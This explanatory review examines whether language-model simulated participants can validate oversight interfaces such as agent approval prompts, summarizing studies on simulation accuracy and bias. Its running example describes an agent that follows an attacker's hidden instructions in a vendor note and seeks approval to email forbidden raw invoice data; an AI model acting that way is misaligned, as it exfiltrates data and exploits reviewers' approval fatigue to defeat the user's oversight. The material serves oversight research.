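# Can simulated participants validate AI oversight and safety interfaces?

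## What are simulated participants, and what would they have to show about an oversight interface?

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer or act as a person in a study would. Social scientists first tried the method on surveys and laboratory experiments. Product teams now also use it for usability testing, in which people work through tasks on a website or app so designers can see where they get stuck. Researchers might also use it to test oversight interfaces, the screens through which a person watches, approves, limits or stops an AI agent. Such an agent is a language model that carries out a task with software tools, for example by searching an inbox, editing files and sending messages.

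Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to email the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the user has forbidden this transfer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents this scenario and tests several dialogs for such requests.

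A team building the dialog might weigh two designs. Prompt A shows the user's original instruction, the pending email and a chronological log of the agent's steps. Prompt B contains the same facts, but a sentence directly above the buttons connects them by explaining that the agent built this attachment from raw invoice rows. To choose between them, the team could recruit 200 people or run 5,000 simulated participants overnight. Simulations of that size are ordinary for the field. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran 6,588 simulated participants for each version of their system in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, the economist John Horton says simulation is attractive because response rates among real people have plummeted and answers take too long to arrive.

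### Making a simulated participant

Simulating a participant starts with a persona, a description of a person for the model to play. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) varied little more than a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson". *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) drew on a scheme of 1,290 attributes, with rules that exclude contradictions such as a person who lives alone in a household of several. The researchers ran simulated studies for twelve industry partners, and in one study the personas appeared to decide the result. Simulated clients preferred one revision of a contract letter over another by 17.25 percentage points, but when the researchers left out the persona descriptions, the other revision led by 15.50 points. The researchers also assembled the prompts differently in the two runs,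 so the personas may not account for the whole reversal.

The researcher next chooses the stimulus, which is what the participant reacts to. It may be a text description, a screenshot or a working page. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, gave models the images from twelve real first-click tests, which ask people where on a screen they would click first to complete a task. *UXAgent* (2025), a system for simulated usability tests, opens the live page in a browser, reduces it to simplified code and describes each segment in words from top to bottom. The choice matters a lot in the invoice case because Prompt B's advantage may come from the sentence's position and how noticeable it is, and a text rendering keeps the wording but loses most of the layout. Whatever the medium, the researcher changes only the feature under test and shows each persona one version.

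The response format determines what counts as an answer. For a choice between set options, Aher and colleagues divide the probability the model gives to each permitted continuation by Z, the total probability of all permitted continuations. If a model gives 0.60 to "Allow", 0.20 to "Deny" and the rest to other text, then Z is 0.80 and the simulated probability of approval is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. They recommend rewording the prompt until Z is close to 1 before looking at the outcome, so that nobody tunes the wording towards a result they want. Other studies collect clicks on regions of an image. Still others let the model write freely and use software to match the text to points on a rating scale, a method that *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes.

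Language models pick their words partly at random, so researchers sample repeatedly, either once from each of many personas or many times from the same one. The repetitions may add little. Kuric and colleagues ran their simulations three times in a pretest, found that the measures hardly changed, and then used single runs. Finally, software calculates the share of approvals for each prompt and the difference between the two. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four decisions that two careful teams could make differently: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to supply, and how to present the rating scales.

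### Where the idea came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) coined the term "silicon sample" in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the records of real respondents to American political surveys into short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3 continue the text. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the overall vote is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories. The model's own P(B) is skewed because the people whose writing trained it don't represent the public, so silicon sampling replaces it with the mix of backstories in a representative survey and keeps the model's P(V | B). The correction therefore works only to the extent that the model accurately predicts how people with each backstory vote. Argyle and colleagues called the broader property "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social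 context in the model mirror those in human groups.

Aher and colleagues extended the approach from surveys to experiments. In their "Turing Experiment", a program takes details of the participants and the experimental condition and outputs a written record of what each participant did. They simulated classic studies, including Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders people to give electric shocks. They also required that neither the procedure nor the model's training data contain earlier data from the experiment, which is hard to ensure, because a model could otherwise reproduce that data. A newly designed approval prompt has no published results to reproduce, so success on famous experiments is a weak guide to how well a simulation will do on the new prompt.

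### Four kinds of simulated participant

A persona-prompted respondent answers questions based on a description of a person, as in both of these early papers. The invoice team could show it a permission prompt and ask what pressing Allow will do.

Digital twins imitate particular living people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. They then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) instead provides survey data for building twins, with answers from 2,058 people to 500 questions. Because every twin has an original, researchers can ask both the same question and compare their answers person by person, which they can't do with an invented persona.

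A user simulator plays the user in a multi-turn conversation with an agent. Developers mostly use it to evaluate the agent, and *COGENT* (2026) points out that the simulated user's replies shape the agent's opportunities to act. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines realism as how closely simulated dialogues reflect those of real users. In the invoice case, a user simulator could ask the agent what report.csv contains before deciding, which many real users might not bother to do.

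The remaining kind is a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites or programs by reading the screen or page code, clicking and typing. *UXAgent* gives each agent a persona and a goal, such as buying a sofa, logs its actions and lets the researcher interview it afterwards. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) reports that agents now stand in for users in usability testing and design evaluation. Engineers have built most of these agents to finish tasks well, and according to *COGENT*, how closely they match human behaviour has received less attention. This is a problem for work on oversight, because the team needs to know how many reviewers do the task badly by skimming the log and clicking Allow.

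### What a good prompt has to do

A consent dialog asks a person to agree to something, typically terms of service or a use of personal data. A warning interrupts a person when software detects a possible danger. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or deny an agent's next action, and for many agents this is the main point where a person can exercise judgment over the work. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared not only about permission but also about whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

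Hossain and colleagues evaluate such a prompt by its unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that reviewers approve, and its legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless proposals that they approve. The second rate is needed because a prompt that frightened reviewers into denying everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero, but the agent could do no work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) likewise scores both the overreach that people block and the required actions that they let the agent complete.

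The two goals can conflict even when software makes the decision. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied phone agents that answer permission pop-ups on their own. A four-step checklist in the agents' instructions nearly stopped them from granting permissions they should have refused, but it also substantially cut the number they correctly granted.

### Treatment effect, variance and correlation

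A treatment effect is the difference in outcome that a change in design or wording causes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with a log like prompt A approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests (32.5%), and reviewers with a summary like prompt B approved 29 of 120 (24.2%), an estimated effect of 8.3 percentage points. Only 20 people used each design, each of them made several of these decisions, and some people are more careless than others. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the data favour the summary but don't rule out no effect.

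The main appeal of using 5,000 simulated participants is a more precise estimate. If the team showed one unsafe request each to 200 people, half with prompt A and half with prompt B, and found similar rates, its estimate of the effect would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 5,000 independent simulated answers, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. But this smaller margin only reflects uncertainty about the answer the model would give over unlimited runs. More runs don't reduce the difference between that answer and the human one.

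Variance, the mean squared distance of answers from their average, measures how spread out they are. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gains 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Human choices varied widely around a median of 17, whereas the models' answers were nearly always 19 or 20. Too little variance can ruin a test of an approval prompt. If every simulated reviewer is attentive and denies the invoice email, both prompts score zero and the test can't show whether one is better.

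Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If three redesigns cut unsafe approvals by 2, 4 and 6 points among people, and by 10, 20 and 30 points in a simulation, the correlation is 1 even though every simulated effect is five times too large. A high correlation can therefore help a team rank designs, but it is little help in estimating how much each design will reduce unsafe approvals.

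### Five claims behind the word "validated"

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) finds little consensus on how to show that simulated participants are valid for studying behaviour. For an oversight interface, part of the problem is that "we validated the prompt" can mean any of at least five claims, which need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the dialog has no defects, such as dead links, buttons whose labels contradict their effects, or sentences with two readings. A simulated participant can expose a defect without resembling any real person. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) run draft questionnaires past 50 personas and look for conflicting interpretations in the model's reasoning. They argue that a question open to four incompatible readings is defective no matter who produced them. The same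 holds for a line in an approval prompt. However, no number of runs can establish that no defects remain.

A team may instead mean that people understand the prompt. When simulated participants interpret the prompt in conflicting ways, they show where a misunderstanding could arise, but not how often users would have it. To learn that, the team has to ask a sample of users what the pending action would do, as Hossain and colleagues did with comprehension questions.

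The claim that design B beats design A is about a treatment effect, so a simulation can be wrong about each design's approval rate and still pick the better design. If simulated reviewers approve unsafe requests less often than people do, by the same amount under both designs, the error cancels when the team subtracts one rate from the other. The team needs evidence that the error is in fact the same. Under validate-then-simulate, a team checks the model against people on earlier prompts and then relies on it for new ones. Hullman and colleagues object that such checks cannot rule out systematic error in the new case. Simulate-then-validate relies less on the model, because the team might screen twenty wordings by simulation and then test the best two with human reviewers. Statistical calibration uses a human sample to estimate and remove the simulation's error. The people who build these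 tools are mostly cautious about relying on simulation alone. Zhu and colleagues offer their results as directions for human testing, and *UXAgent* is meant for pilot runs before a study with real participants.

An absolute claim, such as an unsafe approval rate below 1%, is much harder to support, because there is no second design whose error could cancel out the error in the first. Even the human study could not support it, because if all 200 recruits denied the one unsafe request each of them saw, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be about 1.5%. The mix of requests also matters. Half the proposals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, and people who see an attack once in a thousand prompts may watch less closely.

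The last claim is that the prompt still works after months of use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Testing whether a prompt keeps working requires following the same people through many prompts over time. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, each trial is one persona completing one task, so the five-thousandth participant has had no more exposure to the dialog than the first. A researcher can write earlier approvals into the persona, but then the researcher has supplied the months of use whose effect the test was supposed to measure.

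## How closely do language models reproduce the results of surveys and experiments?

Researchers usually test simulated participants by rerunning human studies with a model and comparing the results. The model may match the direction of an effect, its size, a particular person's answers, or the spread of answers in a population. Published success rates differ in which of these they measure, so a figure such as 85% means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

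### Treatment effects in published experiments

One of the most encouraging results comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* describes how the team had GPT-4 simulate the responses of a representative sample of Americans to 70 preregistered survey experiments, which together tested 476 treatments. A treatment might be a text or short video about vaccines, and the outcome might be the participant's opinion afterwards. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in people, and they were about as accurate as predictions by human experts. GPT-4 did equally well on experiments published after its training, so training leakage, in which the training data already contain a study's materials or results, can't explain the success. However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects,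 as Hullman and colleagues note in their review.

A smaller test also found that a model predicted results about as well as experts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) asked models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation of the model, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

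Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used a different criterion for a match. They counted a finding as reproduced if the simulated effect was in the same direction as the original and statistically significant (too large for chance alone to produce often). They chose 156 experiments in which participants read about an invented situation and say how they would react, and ran them with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* reports nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 of interactions. It also reports that the team added explanations to the materials when a model struggled with a concept, and constraints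 when it gave identical answers in every run. The success rates therefore partly reflect the researchers' changes to the materials.

The models also produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the original study reported none. That range overlaps almost completely with the rate for real effects. Suppose that half of 100 hypotheses are true, and that a model produces a significant effect for 77% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. That would give 76 significant effects, of which 38 or 39 would be real. If a researcher started with even odds on each hypothesis, a significant result from the model would leave those odds almost unchanged.

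This calculation slightly underrates the models. An effect had to point the right way to count as reproduced, so the simulations do give some information about direction. Some of the original null results may also be real effects that a small human sample missed. Still, a significant result in a simulation of this kind is weak evidence that any effect exists, and the same is true when a team uses simulation to screen designs.

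Cui and colleagues also found that the simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones on their chosen scale, and that success rates were significantly lower for studies of race, gender and ethics. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes was about 0.5, well below Hewitt's 0.85. This gap can't be attributed to the models alone, because the two collections differ in topic and method, and noisier human estimates would lower the correlation even if the models were equally good.

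Other collections of studies give similar rates for simple effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of 84 out of 111 main effects from media research (76%), but only 27% of interactions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which measure behaviour outside the laboratory, with 78% accuracy. Their framework was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran nine laboratory experiments on business operations with 11 models. The largest Qwen 2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, reproduced seven of them, while the version with 7 billion failed to reproduce six. The experiment that models most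 often failed to reproduce was about how waiting time affects what people buy.

The low rates for interactions matter because many claims about oversight interfaces involve interactions. For example, a designer may want to know whether a summary helps novices more than experts, or whether it helps only when the log is long. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* notes that interactions also replicate poorly among people, partly because detecting them takes larger samples, so some of the failures may be due to the original studies.

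### How a high correlation can hide a wrong answer

A correlation of 0.85 describes a whole collection of experiments, but a team making one decision needs to know how far off a single prediction could be. The simulated effects account for about 72% of the variance in the measured effects (0.85² ≈ 0.72). The remaining 28% is scatter around the trend. The standard deviation of that scatter, which is the typical size of a prediction error, is √0.28, or about 0.53 times the standard deviation of the measured effects.

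For example, suppose the measured effects in the collection have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even if researchers corrected perfectly for the simulation's exaggeration of effects, a typical error would be 5 × 0.53 ≈ 2.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a corrected prediction of 8 points would have the wrong sign about 0.1% of the time, and a corrected prediction of 2 points about 22% of the time. Part of this error is sampling error in the human studies, so the model's own errors are somewhat smaller.

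Comparing several wordings of one prompt is harder still, because their effects will probably be close together. If the corrected predictions for a set of wordings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the typical error is still 2.6 points, the correlation within that set falls to 1 / √(1² + 2.6²) ≈ 0.36. The high correlation for the whole collection came from pooling strong and weak treatments on many subjects. We can't infer from it whether similar wordings share an error that would cancel when they are compared.

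### Digital twins and the 85% figure

Digital twins allow a stricter, person-by-person comparison. When Park and colleagues first published their twins, they reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is adjusted for people's inconsistency. The researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the consistency of the person it simulated, so the twins' unadjusted accuracy was below 85%. On the same adjusted scale, simulations that had only demographic details scored about 70%.

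*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the study, reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, and gives the raw figures. On 150 survey questions, participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Twins built from the interviews matched 69.4% of answers, and twins that also had the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8%. The table below adds two calculations. The first divides each method's accuracy by 79.5%, as in the original headline figure. The second uses the accuracy of always guessing the sample's most common answer as a baseline, and shows how much of the gap between that baseline and 79.5% each method closes.

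| Source of the answer | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Distance covered from most common answer to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | below zero |
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

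Even a crude guess gets a high normalised score, since choosing the most common answer scores 75%. A demographic persona barely improves on that, even with a frontier model. This matters for product teams, because the personas they typically write contain an age, a job and a few attitudes. Short self-descriptions written by the participants did no better, at 59.7%.

The interviews close half the gap left by guessing, and interviews plus surveys close two thirds. An ordinary statistical model, trained on demographics and on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 72.6%, almost the same as the best twins. But unlike the twins, it needed other people's answers to the target question. In economic games played for real money, the richer information did not help. The average error was 0.29 for the best-informed twins and 0.27 for those with only demographics, compared with 0.21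 when people repeated the games themselves.

Toubia and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025 with GPT-4.1-mini. Their twins scored 71.72% on questions held back from the prompt, and the people themselves scored 81.72% when retested, which the team reports as a ratio of about 88%. The scoring gave partial credit, so a twin that answers 4 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 83%. Random guessing scored 59.17% under this rule, and the twins covered 56% of the distance from that score to the human retest. Random guessing is a low baseline, as the General Social Survey figures show, and always choosing the typical answer might have scored higher. The team also tried other models, formats and prompts, including fine-tuning on 500 people, and every version they tabulated scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

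The same twins then took part in classic experiments on judgment and decision-making. In experiments that gave different people different versions of a question, the human participants reproduced ten known effects, and the twins reproduced six of those ten. The twins matched people in two of the five experiments that gave everyone the same questions. In one of the failures, the twins showed the opposite of the sunk cost effect, which is the tendency to keep using something because one has already paid for it.

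The twins also failed on a decision much like an approval prompt. Participants had to accept or refuse a vaccine that carried a 5% chance of death but prevented a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused, but only 4% of their twins did. Twins can therefore match most of people's survey answers and still badly mispredict how a group will respond to a yes-or-no decision about risk.

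### Matching a whole population

A team studying a choice between Allow and Deny may need only the simulated share for each option to be right, not each person's choice. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of match on 20 datasets, from opinion polls to economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. For most models, they described a group and asked the model to state what percentage would choose each option, rather than simulating people one at a time.

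The score rests on total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another to make two distributions identical. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an equal split across the options, then

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction as far off as an equal split scores 0. Suppose 32.5% of people approve an unsafe request, the rate for the log in the invoice experiment. An equal split misses by 17.5 points. A model that predicts 20% misses by 12.5 points and scores about 29, while a model that predicts no approvals scores about −86. The benchmark divides by the equal split's average error across each dataset, so that questions with a nearly equal human split don't produce extreme scores.

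Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than guessing an equal split. In the invoice example, a score of 40.8 would correspond to an error of about 10 points. That is larger than the 8.3-point difference between the two prompts, although the same error on both would cancel out.

The average also covers very different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion polls but 5.5 on choices between risky gambles and −38.2 on one set of moral dilemmas. Approving an agent's action is a choice under risk, so the gambles score is more relevant here than the poll score. Models were also worse at predicting specific groups than the population as a whole, especially groups defined by religious practice.

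Larger models did better, so the gap may close as AI improves. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. The sample is small, and all the models in the benchmark predate the current generation. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5.

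Researchers have also trained a model specifically on human behaviour. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. According to Hullman and colleagues, its developers present it as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The developers measured its accuracy by the probability it gave to participants' actual choices, including participants and experiments it had not seen in training. On SimBench, which contains other kinds of task, Centaur scored 8.5, while an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 16.6. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur's answers differed notably from people's when small changes to wording greatly altered the meaning. This is a serious weakness for testing approval prompts,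 where changing one word, as from "send the totals" to "send the rows", can change what the user is approving.

### Do realistic answers lead to the right conclusion?

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether a simulation whose answers look like those of real people can also be trusted to estimate treatment effects. It uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. For each person, three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted climate beliefs, support for policies and a measure of environmental action.

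On a scale of 0 to 100, the language models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, and two ordinary regression models missed by 23 to 24. But the language models missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of being trained on human data from this experiment. Checking only the individual answers would not have revealed this gap. Across countries, the accuracy of the answers and the accuracy of the effects had a rank correlation of just 0.10.

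Li and Ji then used the control group, which had received no message, to choose the best prompt, as a careful team might. This prompt showed the model answers from similar respondents. It brought individual answers closer to the human ones for all three models but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The three models are old and cheap, and stronger ones may do better. The validation method is a more lasting problem, because a team testing a new approval prompt will often have human answers only to an existing approval prompt.

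*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tests whether a researcher would draw the same conclusions from simulated data as from human data after analysing both in exactly the same way. In the experiment, which is unusually close to interface design, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them saw a label next to each headline giving an AI system's verdict, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Hoq and Weninger turned each human rating into a prompt with the same headline, the same label if there was one, and a short persona. They ran the prompts on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

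All three models reproduced the finding that the labels changed ratings, but the size of the effect varied between models. Among people, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variance that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma and 16.8% for Llama. A designer who relied on Llama would have concluded that the labels strongly affected ratings.

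People also rated headlines that favoured their own political side about half a point higher than headlines that favoured the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, Gemma reproduced 36%, and Llama showed no gap. GPT-5.2 came closest to the human results on most measures, but the effect of the labels varied modestly with political affiliation in people and only negligibly in GPT-5.2. A study that used only GPT-5.2 would therefore have supported the claim that the labels work but missed that their effect differs between political groups.

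### Models released in 2026

Few studies have tested the newest models, and results from GPT-4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't establish how current models perform. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predict how groups of Europeans answer opinion surveys, with some example answers in the prompt. Opus 5 got the direction of group differences right in 82.9% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics. A model that predicted no difference would get half credit. Opus 5.5 was, however, more accurate than Opus 5 at predicting the distribution of answers to new questions. Its total variation distance was 0.033, which means about 3% of answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Such distances are small partly because groups in the same country answer similarly.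 On another set of questions, using the national figure for every group gave a distance of only 0.056.

The clearest sign of progress in predicting treatment effects comes from asking models to forecast the effects directly, without simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked how large each effect would be. To limit the chance that a model had seen the results in training, she used only papers whose results became public after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026.

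Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, and the average miss was 0.098. For an outcome like approval, with a rate of about 30%, these misses are roughly 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median miss of 0.082 and an average miss of 0.122. Newer models were generally more accurate. On the same papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1 and 0.021 for Astra, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

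Astra also exaggerated effects much less than the earlier simulations did. For every extra unit of effect it forecast, the reported effect rose by 0.86 units, whereas the simulated participants in the study by Cui and colleagues roughly doubled or tripled the strength of effects. The two studies cover different experiments and different generations of model, so the improvement can't be credited to direct forecasting alone.

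The average miss is nearly twice the median because some forecasts were far off, and a few papers account for much of the squared error. Vivalt also asked the models for a range with each forecast, and the ranges tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. A team choosing between prompts A and B could request a forecast and a range in a single query, at a fraction of the cost of 5,000 simulated participants. However, Vivalt tested this method on economic interventions, not on people deciding whether to let an agent send an email.

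## In what ways do simulated answers depart from human ones?

An accuracy score shows how large a simulation's errors are, but not what kind. The kind matters in a test of an approval prompt because some errors hide a real difference between two designs, while others create a difference that human participants would not show.

### Too little variety

Simulated participants resemble one another more than people do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 sample and put the same questions to each person's digital twin. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's. When asked about fathers' education, almost all the twins answered "high school."

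A language model has a default answer to a question even when the prompt describes nobody in particular. Personal details move a twin's answer away from that default, but not far enough. The twins' answers differed from those of a model with an empty profile by an average of 0.175 of the answer scale, and from those of the people they were imitating by 0.252. The researchers also tried other randomness settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but performance stayed modest at best.

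Repeated runs of one model don't supply the missing variety either. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, gave 50 models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning and ran each question ten times. The repeated answers varied so little that the researchers also asked the models to state how a group's answers would be distributed. This sameness can reverse a finding. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, but in Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, copies of one model agreed with each other so often that their estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points too low.

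Much of the danger with an approval prompt comes from the least attentive reviewers. Suppose attention follows a bell curve, and anyone more than one standard deviation below the average misses the attack and clicks Allow. About 16% of people would approve the unsafe request. If a better prompt raised everyone's attention by half a standard deviation, the rate would fall to about 7%, an improvement of 9 points. A simulation with the same average attention but half the spread would give rates of about 2% and 0.1%, so the improvement would look like 2 points. Simulations usually exaggerate effects, but this one would understate the effect because it has too few careless reviewers.

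A team that uses a simulation to plan a human study will also recruit too few people if the simulated answers vary too little, because the number needed is proportional to the variance of people's answers. Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026), in *AI as Respondent*, had five models rate descriptions of families that people in China and the United States had already rated. The variance of the ratings was 2.4 to 2.6 among people and 1.1 to 2.1 among the models. A team that planned with the lowest figure would recruit fewer than half the people it needed.

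### Answers that are too accurate

Simulated participants can give implausibly correct answers, which Aher and colleagues call "hyper-accuracy distortion". They asked simulated participants to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. On five questions from an earlier study of 52 people, the median answer from both ChatGPT and GPT-4 was exactly right, and the middle half of the answers were identical. Earlier GPT models did not seem to show the distortion, so the researchers suspect that it comes from training that makes models more truthful. Lin (2024) argues in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that developers build models to exceed average human performance, so there is little reason to expect average human answers from them.

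Telling a model to be fallible may not make it err as people do. The prompt for the digital twins asked them to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", yet the twins were much more accurate than people on factual questions about fees and surcharges. Common irrational tendencies can disappear too. Bose tested the sunk cost effect, which makes people about 35 points more likely to continue a failing project. In gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the effect never exceeded 2 points in either direction.

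In the invoice case, this error would mostly affect prompt A, because a person may skim its log but a model processes the whole log every time. The model may therefore deny the request under both prompts, which would make the summary in prompt B look useless. Subtracting one approval rate from the other would not remove the error, because the simulation is less realistic for prompt A than for prompt B. The team could tell the model to play a hurried reader, but then those instructions would largely determine how much the reader misses.

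Other biases could raise approval rates. The twins objected less to hiring algorithms than the people did and tended to answer as if technology were a safe tool under human control. A simulated reviewer with that outlook might trust an agent more than a real user would.

Wu and colleagues found that larger and newer models match people's average judgments better, but this match is improving much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. The average answers of the best models, released by April 2026, accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers in text experiments, 58% in image experiments and 43% in video experiments. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave figures of 92% to 95%.

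### Stereotyped groups

When a persona does change a model's answer, the change often follows a stereotype. Peng, Gui and colleagues gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, but the twins' responses differed by only 0.132 from those of personas with just 14 demographic facts, about half the twins' distance from the real people. Conservatives in the human sample supported regulating fees less than liberals did. The twins reproduced this pattern but exaggerated liberals' support.

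Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson in which models answered opinion-style questions as members of a social group, including questions about what membership is like. The answers were closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members wrote about themselves, possibly because much of the text about a group comes from people outside it. Models are also less consistent when a persona's views conflict with its profile, as when a political conservative welcomes immigration.

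Some simulations instead erase differences between groups. In *AI as Respondent*, the models flattened differences between subgroups and missed a gender-related pattern in the human answers. A team therefore can't correct simulated group differences by shrinking them all by the same factor.

Suppose the team wants to know whether older users need a simpler approval prompt. Simulated 70-year-olds might misread the log because texts often portray older people as confused by computers, or they might read it the same way simulated 30-year-olds do. Neither result would be good evidence about real 70-year-olds. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so a simulation may be least reliable for some of the users who most need a clear prompt.

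### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

People usually ignore small changes in wording unless the meaning changes. Models can react to changes that keep the meaning and miss changes that alter it. To test whether models notice changes of meaning, Schröder and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts and reworded each so that it looked almost the same but meant something different. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". A total of 374 people rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

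| Who gave the ratings | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, changed wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
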